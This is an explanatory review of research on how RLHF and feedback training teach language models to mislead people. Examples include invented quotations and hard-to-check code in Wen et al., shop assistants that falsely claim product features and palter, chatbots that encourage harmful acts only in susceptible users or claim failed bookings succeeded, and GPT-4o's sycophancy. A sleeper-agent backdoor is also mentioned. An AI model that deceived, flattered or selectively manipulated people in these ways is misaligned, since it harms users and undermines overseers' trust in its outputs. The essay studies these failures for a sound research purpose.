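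Wen's team wanted to know whether models learn to mislead people through ordinary training, when nobody steers them towards it. They called this *unintended sophistry*, as opposed to the *intended sophistry* of earlier experiments, which had built the behaviour in. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code whenever a trigger appeared in its instructions. Another used rewards designed to be easy to exploit. A 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues tested people with a model instructed to deceive them.

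### Judges with three minutes

The reading task used questions from QuALITY about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments). For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the wrong answer that people had voted for most often, then wrote an argument for its choice. The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which the researchers had first trained to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study.

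They then applied RLHF with two reward models. The *task-specific* one was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about the same kind of question. The *general* one was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote Python programs for APPS, a set of algorithm problems, and was rewarded during training for passing the two simplest tests.

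Wen and colleagues recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the reading answers. Each judge saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and an interface for running their own tests. The researchers chose these judges from 45 and 20 candidates, respectively, dropping those who were careless, cheated or agreed with the model blindly. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell the judges whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF. A verdict counted as approval if the judge was more than 50% confident that the output was right.

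They compared the models before and after RLHF on 250 questions for each task:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

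The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, it was 24.1 percentage points higher in one reading setting, 23.5 in the other and 18.3 in programming. With the task-specific reward, the judges ended up misjudging more than half of these answers.

Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs, so a few gullible judges do not explain the result. The judges also tried at least as hard on these outputs. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

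In three minutes, though, a judge reading 250 words a minute could get through only about a fifth of a 5,000-token passage, which is roughly 3,700 words. The judges were in much the same position as the judge in Lang and colleagues' software example, who saw only a log. They could look up a quotation, but they mostly had to decide whether the argument sounded right.

### How the wrong answers got through

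In the reading task, the model invented evidence even before RLHF, but its made-up quotations were sometimes nonsense, and some supported the other answer. After RLHF, its inventions became more persuasive. In a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even a judge who checked them.

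The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which revealed the flaw in its argument. The trained model defended one answer throughout and made subtler errors about cause and effect.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. One program passed four of a judge's tests, and the judge was completely certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges stopped following the code and relied on their tests. In another case, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full tests and the trained model's passed 26.8%, but the judge rejected the starting model's program because its clear layout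 made the error easy to find. Trained models also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Several of these changes, such as making arguments more consistent and keeping programs from crashing on unusual inputs, would improve a correct answer. They did harm here because correctness did not improve with them, so the judges lost the signs they had used to recognise bad work.

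Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a *probe*, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity. The method had scored 99.3% (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect) on the "sleeper agent", the model trained to write insecure code on a trigger. On the RLHF models it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned a distinct bad behaviour that the probe could detect, while the RLHF model may have represented its wrong answers in much the same way as its right ones. In that case the model would have misled people much as the robot hand did, without any intention that a detector could pick up.

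To test whether the flawed reward was responsible, Wen's team repeated the training as a control with the true reward, which gave credit only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than in the original training. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone does not make wrong answers persuasive. The team also took the gain in correctness as a sign that their training code worked. But the control did not use a reward model, so it could not reveal a mistake in the reward model's input.

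### What the reward model could not see

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported such a mistake in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and the ICLR 2026 blog track later published their analysis. They had set out to extend the original work and at first reproduced part of it. In the reading task with the general reward model, the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model released by the original team already answered B 88.5% of the time.

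Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the training code, which cut every story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Llama 2 can read 4,096 tokens, so some cutting was unavoidable, but much less than that. They gave GPT-4o both versions of each story and asked whether the short one was still enough to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases it was not, so the trained model usually had to guess.

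The reward models had even less information. During reinforcement learning, both received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but none of the story, so neither could tell a real quotation from an invented one. The task-specific reward model was not given the stories when it was trained on people's verdicts either.

Suppose a judge without access to the story approves 80% of polished arguments and 50% of clumsy ones, whether or not the answer is right. A model that starts with half its answers right and half its arguments polished wins approval 65% of the time. If training makes every argument polished, approval rises to 80%, and the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers instead of 65%. Correctness stays at 50% because the reward does not depend on it. The table of results shows the same pattern, which can arise even if the judge does not prefer falsehood and the model does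 not find lying easier than telling the truth.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the pipeline for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000 tokens. They asked the model to reason before answering rather than after. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to resemble those of an earlier study in which people judged debates about the same stories, and added labels for quotations that did not match the text. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance with two answers.

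To separate the effect of the missing stories from that of the other changes, they did another run that kept the new model and instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from the stories. But the original failure, in which reward rises as accuracy falls, did not return.

This run complicates the critics' explanation that the failure was entirely due to the missing information, because the information was missing again and the failure did not occur. The change of model or of instructions must also have mattered. The critics did not find out which, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days.

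The re-examination also defines reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down, whereas Wen and colleagues' main result was that approval went up while accuracy stayed flat. A model stuck near chance could still produce that result. Showing whether the repaired models had become better at passing off wrong answers would require human judges, and the re-examination did not use any.

The faults in the programming task were milder. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have rewarded dense code, which would help explain why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment but would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect.

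### The original team's reply

The original team told the critics that it had deliberately hidden the story from the reward model to simulate annotators who don't have time to check a long text for every answer. Human judges in the earlier debate study had also worked without the full story. The team added that popular training software often truncates long inputs and that many companies cannot afford to do otherwise. It still considered the misleading behaviour unintended because it had never instructed the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception.

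This reply is partly convincing, because hurried annotators do skip the source, and a reward model trained on their ratings will also score answers without checking the source. But a hurried reader can still look up a quotation, which the reward model had no way to do. The judges in the debate study also had a tool that showed which quotations came from the story, and depending on the condition, they could hear the opposing side or question the model.

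The reply is weaker on the truncation of the trained model's own input. Hiding the story from the judge imitates a real weakness of judges, but truncating it for the model does not, and it removes the model's chance of earning approval by being right. Small companies may well train models this way by accident, but that would be a faulty version of RLHF, not the standard pipeline that the original abstract describes.

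The paper also did not make the design clear. An appendix table omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the trained model's inputs, even though that model saw the beginning of the passage. Readers therefore could not tell from the table what each model saw.

### What survives

The measurements on people still stand, since nobody has rerun them or found fault with how the judges worked. They show that a model trained against a judge that cannot check its claims becomes better at misleading people who can check only some of them. This result was not guaranteed, because the automatic judges used in training did not have the story and the people did, but the model's persuasive habits carried over.

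The reading experiments do not show that RLHF makes models favour convincing people over being correct when both are possible. In the repaired run, the model had what it needed to answer correctly, the reward model could recognise correct answers, and accuracy rose by more than 20 points.

Nobody measured how convincing the repaired model's remaining mistakes were. If they were as convincing as the original model's, with judges accepting 70% of them, judges would wrongly accept about 20% of all answers, since 28% are wrong. The original model's figure was about 22% before training and about 35% after. A model can therefore make more convincing mistakes and still mislead people less often, if it makes few enough of them. Telling whether training has helped requires measuring approval, correctness and the false positive rate.

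The programming result is stronger evidence. The model saw most of the problem descriptions in full, and the training reward came from running the program, so it carried some information about correctness. Correctness still barely improved, while judges accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often. But a grader that runs two easy tests is weak, and developers who use dozens of tests leave a model much less room to earn reward for wrong programs. The result therefore applies best to work that judges only spot-check.

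### A shop assistant that knows the answer

In the reading task, the model usually had no way to be right, so it never had to choose between the truth and a pleasing answer. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a case where the model did have to choose. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. An AI shop assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer saw little more than the prices and had to ask. If the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution and the cheapest one lacked it, the honest answer would disappoint them.

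The models came from the same team's *RLHS* project. In the ordinary version of the training, without hindsight, the customer rated the conversation before learning how the product turned out. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters played the customer, and the researchers trained Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on its ratings. As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the customer's benefit fell below zero. *RLHS* defines this benefit as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the required feature, and, for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

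Liang and colleagues then varied what the assistant knew about the feature the customer wanted. The feature was present, absent or unspecified, and there were equally many cases of each:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant told customers that a product had the feature about twice as often, but its own information supported the claim only 39% of the time, down from about 73%.

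The training did not seem to make the models more confused about the facts. The researchers estimated each model's *belief* by giving it a multiple-choice question about the feature and reading off the probability it put on each option. They compared these beliefs with its claims using a *Bullshit Index*:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives to a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A model that reports its beliefs scores near 0. So does a systematic liar, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, only in reverse. A model that praises every product regardless scores near 1. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The models still had the relevant information but relied on it much less when talking to customers.

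The models also became more likely to *palter*, meaning to mislead someone with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The loss of customer benefit associated with paltering rose from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after, on a scale where the worst purchase scores −1 and the best scores 1. These figures are less reliable than the ones for false claims. Paltering is harder to identify than, say, a false claim that a television has 8K resolution. An AI model labelled the replies, and when people labelled them, they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict.

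Misleading language also rose less outside the shop. On a separate set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of AI assistant, the four forms that the team tracked rose by about 8% to 10%, compared with 27% to 58% in the shop.

An experiment with 200 people tested the effect on actual customers. They shopped with an assistant trained either on immediate ratings or on ratings given after a simulated outcome:

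| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning what they had bought | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The ratings right after the conversation were almost identical, so a company that collected only those could not have told the two assistants apart. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, these ratings also did not correlate significantly with how well the customer had done. The experiment covered ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies. It did not include the model from before training, so it compares two kinds of training but does not measure the harm done by either.

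These results avoid the main objection to the reading experiments, because the assistant had the facts and misled people anyway. But they share the other limitation, that the judge could not check the claim before rating it. The judge during training was also an AI model playing a role. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts trouble when the judge cannot check claims. The results are good evidence that RLHF rewards convincing people when the judge's information comes mostly from the model. They do not show how often annotators are in that position, or how many would be misled.

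### When annotators prefer agreement

Ratings from real people have a bias that does not depend on missing information. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* both trace the evidence to Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study, which found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and looked for a cause in existing human preference data. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

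This does not settle how much RLHF adds, since an assistant could pick up sycophancy from the text it first learned from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* works out when training on such preferences makes it worse. Suppose a user states a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees with it before RLHF. If training uses a KL penalty as in the earlier worked example, with strength k, the probability changes by

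p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

m₁ is the average of exp(k × reward) over the answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. For small k, this depends on whether agreeing answers receive more reward on average. For large k, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make m₁ larger even if agreeing answers receive less reward on average. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, p is close to zero and training changes little.

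Correcting answers can earn a higher average reward even when annotators usually prefer agreeing ones. The formula that turns choices into scores uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other, so strong preferences count for much more than mild ones. Suppose annotators choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten. In the tenth, the correction is so clear that they choose it 99% of the time. The nine mild preferences add up to about 3.6 in favour of agreement, and the strong one counts 4.6 against it, so the correcting answers earn the higher reward on average.

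The paper then tested how publicly available reward models score answers that agree with false beliefs. The researchers took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as suggesting the wrong answer or asking whether the model was sure. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. In 30% to 40% of cases, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score.

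Optimising more strongly for the reward, by picking the best of a larger number of answers, made the model agree with false beliefs more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less often where it favoured correction. Overall, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

RLHF therefore pushed towards the truth on most of these questions and away from it on a large minority. An average over all questions would hide both effects. Because the correct answers are known, the experiment separates what the reward favours from what is true. But the researchers had instructed the model to write half the answers as agreement and half as correction, and the reward models were public and may differ from those that companies use on their own products.

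The paper offers two explanations for the annotators' preference. They may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and reward the answer for agreeing with them. If the second explanation matters, the bias should be stronger when users rate answers to their own questions than when separate annotators rate them. This conjecture, which the paper does not test, is a reason to expect more sycophancy from training on users' own ratings than from training on paid annotators' ratings. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between the two kinds of feedback. They doubt that the reading experiments reveal much about feedback from annotators, but they accept that optimising for users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

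## What happens when the judge is a user, a customer or a voter?

Unlike a paid annotator, a user rates answers to their own questions, often after hoping for a particular reply, and lives with the result. If a chatbot tells someone they were right to walk out of a family dinner, that person may lose touch with a sister, whereas an annotator loses nothing by approving the answer.

The conversation can also change the user before they rate it, as flattery did to Hugh in the earlier example about the accounts. A model has little chance to do this to an annotator who compares two finished answers, but it has a chance with a user in every conversation.

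A model also knows more about its users than about annotators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general. It can learn a good deal about a user from their messages, and from earlier conversations if it has a memory.

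Companies still have good reasons to train on users' ratings. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free, they come from the people the product is for, and satisfied users tend to come back.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested what a model would learn from such feedback. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training made it behave well in most of their test conversations. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, which lasted one or two turns. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, and they repeated this until satisfaction stopped rising.

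| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | News that the booking had worked, though the booking tool had failed out of sight | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | To leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
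| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers designed these simulated users to rate harmful answers highly. They admit that the advice setting is unrealistic because the user always enjoys the risky choice. The results therefore show what a model learns from users it can exploit, but they don't measure how common such users are.

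### Harming only the users who reward it

In real therapy-style chats, many people would rate an uncomfortable truth higher than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users, of whom as few as 2% rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. Each user came with a background note, which for the 2% included hints that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

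The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to advise everyone else properly. It did so even when the notes gave no sign of gullibility, as long as they differed in some other way between the two groups.

Even if only 2% of users are susceptible, a model can raise its average rating by treating them differently. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 on average and encouragement 0, while susceptible users rate good advice 0.2 and encouragement 1. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.788, and giving everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns 0.804 by encouraging only the susceptible users. The average is only 0.016 higher than with good advice for everyone, and 98% of users see no change.

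Ordinary tests are also likely to miss the problem. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Even models trained entirely on exploitable users often scored no worse than before training, and the scores of the model trained with 2% exploitable users showed no difference.

The first of two safeguards they tried was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data, but it improved benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

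The second safeguard was a separate AI judge that removed harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The model learned to cast doubt on the trip instead, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most obvious cases, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline conversations that got through.

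When the researchers had a model write out private reasoning before it answered, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a supervisor reading it would mostly have found concern for the user's wellbeing. The model reasoned its way to different advice for two copies of the same user that differed only in the traits attached to them. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer.

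### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety, and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures for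 how much each change contributed.

A useful signal can do this if its weight becomes too large. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' clicks give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the clicks have weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

honest answer: 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the honest answer as long as clicks have less than a third of the weight, and begins to favour flattery just above that, even though neither signal has changed.

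Before the release, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive test results and launched the model.

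The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the flaw because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. The ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment had the same weakness.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals that exposed the problem, so users' opinions had some value. People can apparently enjoy a flattering answer and still dislike being flattered for days.

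OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for volunteers and gave more weight to hands-on testing. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight and to offer users more personalisation.

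Long-term satisfaction is closer to considered approval than a click is, but a person can remain satisfied with a chatbot that has given them bad advice. Personalisation gives users more control, but it also makes it easier for a model to learn to treat people differently, as Williams and colleagues' model did with the 2%. They warn that a user could accidentally teach a chatbot harmful habits through its memory, and that nobody else would see those habits.

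### Selling to an audience

Customers and voters usually don't rate an AI system. They buy something, vote or change their minds, and a company can train a model on those results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with simulated audiences. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each item a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, chose between them. One method trained the model on the versions that won. Another also trained it to predict what the characters thought of each version.

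El and Zou then compared each trained model's messages with those of its untrained version, and had GPT-4o check the messages for false or misleading content. With the second method, the results were:

| | How often the audience preferred the trained model | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
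| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. But in one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic than its table because they are relative increases from low starting points. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation is an increase in the share of misleading posts from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the headline pairs also combine separate experiments. In the elections setting, for example, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama, while the 22.3% rise in disinformation reported beside it comes from Qwen.

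Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular. Like the reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading task, the audience never saw the product descriptions or news stories behind the messages, so it could not reward accuracy directly, and accuracy could rise or fall. The ten comparisons also covered populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, and in nine of them the change was in the harmful direction.

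Like the simulated audience, people preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, and the participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience. The participants were choosing which description would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show how many of them were misled by the false claims.

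### Persuasion and accuracy

A political campaign wants to change people's opinions, which may mean arguing with them instead of agreeing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models persuade people and how accurate the models are when they do. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular view. Participants reported their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Fact-checking software rated more than 466,000 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

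The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to offer facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so the voters were less exposed to targeting than the therapy users in Williams and colleagues' work, who wanted the harmful advice.

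Most of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time with other instructions.
- That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 points lower.
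- Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict changes of opinion, then had it pick the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. With openly available Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The last of these is also best-of-n, with a voter's change of mind as the reward. The team estimated that a system combining the most persuasive conditions would move opinions by 15.9 points instead of the average 9.4. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16%, or between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation compared with about one.

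The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models probably made false claims because the reward favours quantity, and a model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes gets more of them wrong. Developers might therefore be able to penalise false claims without losing much persuasiveness. Consistent with this, training the Llama models to imitate earlier successful conversations made their claims more accurate without making the models less persuasive.

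A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change. But they were paid volunteers who talked for nine minutes on average, and busy voters may not listen for that long. Models have continued to improve at persuasion, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they now do better than skilled human persuaders.

### Advice on personal conflicts

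Accuracy is only one part of benefit. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured people's ratings of an AI adviser separately from the advice's effects on them.

In the researchers' first test, 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on the forum explained that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's wish to clean up and blamed the park.

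Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming or critical chatbot for eight turns. Relative to the critical version, the affirming version changed the average answers by:

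| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the imagined conflicts. After critical advice, 75% of the messages contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 50% after affirming advice.

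A company that collected only ratings would therefore have chosen the adviser that made people less willing to repair their relationships. When participants were told whether the advice came from a person or an AI, they trusted the AI less, but its advice influenced them just as much.

Participants also found it hard to recognise flattery, and called the affirming chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Stanford University (2026) suggests this is because the models rarely told users they were right, and instead used neutral, academic language. For example, one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money.

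These experiments have two weaknesses as measurements of harm. The first is that the live chats compared two chatbots only with each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) told one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done. The results therefore don't show whether either chatbot left people worse off than no advice. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

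The second weakness is that nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, which the researchers chose because they were ambiguous. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had already blamed the person, so it is easier to call the affirming reply bad advice.

A letter in *Science* by Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, raised further questions about the methods. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng's team accepted that any single human standard is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an outside opinion, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Strangers on a forum may also be harsher than a friend. These limitations affect the estimate of the models' sycophancy, but not the finding that people preferred the adviser that made them less willing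 to apologise.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic adviser

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, added the missing comparisons. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The neutral chatbot presented several points of view without taking sides.

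Participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after the conversations. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The sycophantic chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people they knew did, which seemed to account for part of the difference.

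The harm was small, and several other measures showed none. Participants spent as much time with other people as before and were no less humble about their own opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person in a conflict more than one with the neutral chatbot. This makes Cheng and colleagues' findings look less alarming, since part of the gap they measured may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. But if people hear neutral replies as approval, a neutral chatbot may have some of the same effect.

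The preference for sycophancy was much clearer than the harm. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention its objective advice.

### When sycophantic advice helps

The strongest evidence against a general harm is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to forecast the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

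The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It gave users 63% more arguments for their first inclination than against it and flattered them in every task. A comparison with 54 other models showed that this was typical. Yet the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a right answer, people who had used it were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

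Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, because even a one-sided adviser mentions some considerations the user had missed. The more sycophantic version narrowed the differences between people's choices less than the ordinary version did, which supports this explanation. But even that version did not push people's choices further apart than having no chatbot did.

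Users also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. For these decisions, the chatbot that users preferred was also better for them.

The results probably differ from those of the studies of personal conflict because people wanted different things. Someone choosing an investment for real money wants to choose well, and an adviser who only agrees is no help. Someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mostly want to hear that they were right. The accuracy result also covers only the tasks with a right answer. For decisions such as how much to give away, Conlon and Schwardmann showed that people felt more confident in their choices, but confidence is another form of approval and doesn't show that they chose better.

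*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites two other experiments that found harm. In one, sycophantic help kept people from correcting their misconceptions in a technical task. In the other, sycophantic conversations made people's political views more extreme and more certain, though Conlon and Schwardmann note that ordinary chatbots had no such effect and that models with special instructions only sometimes did.

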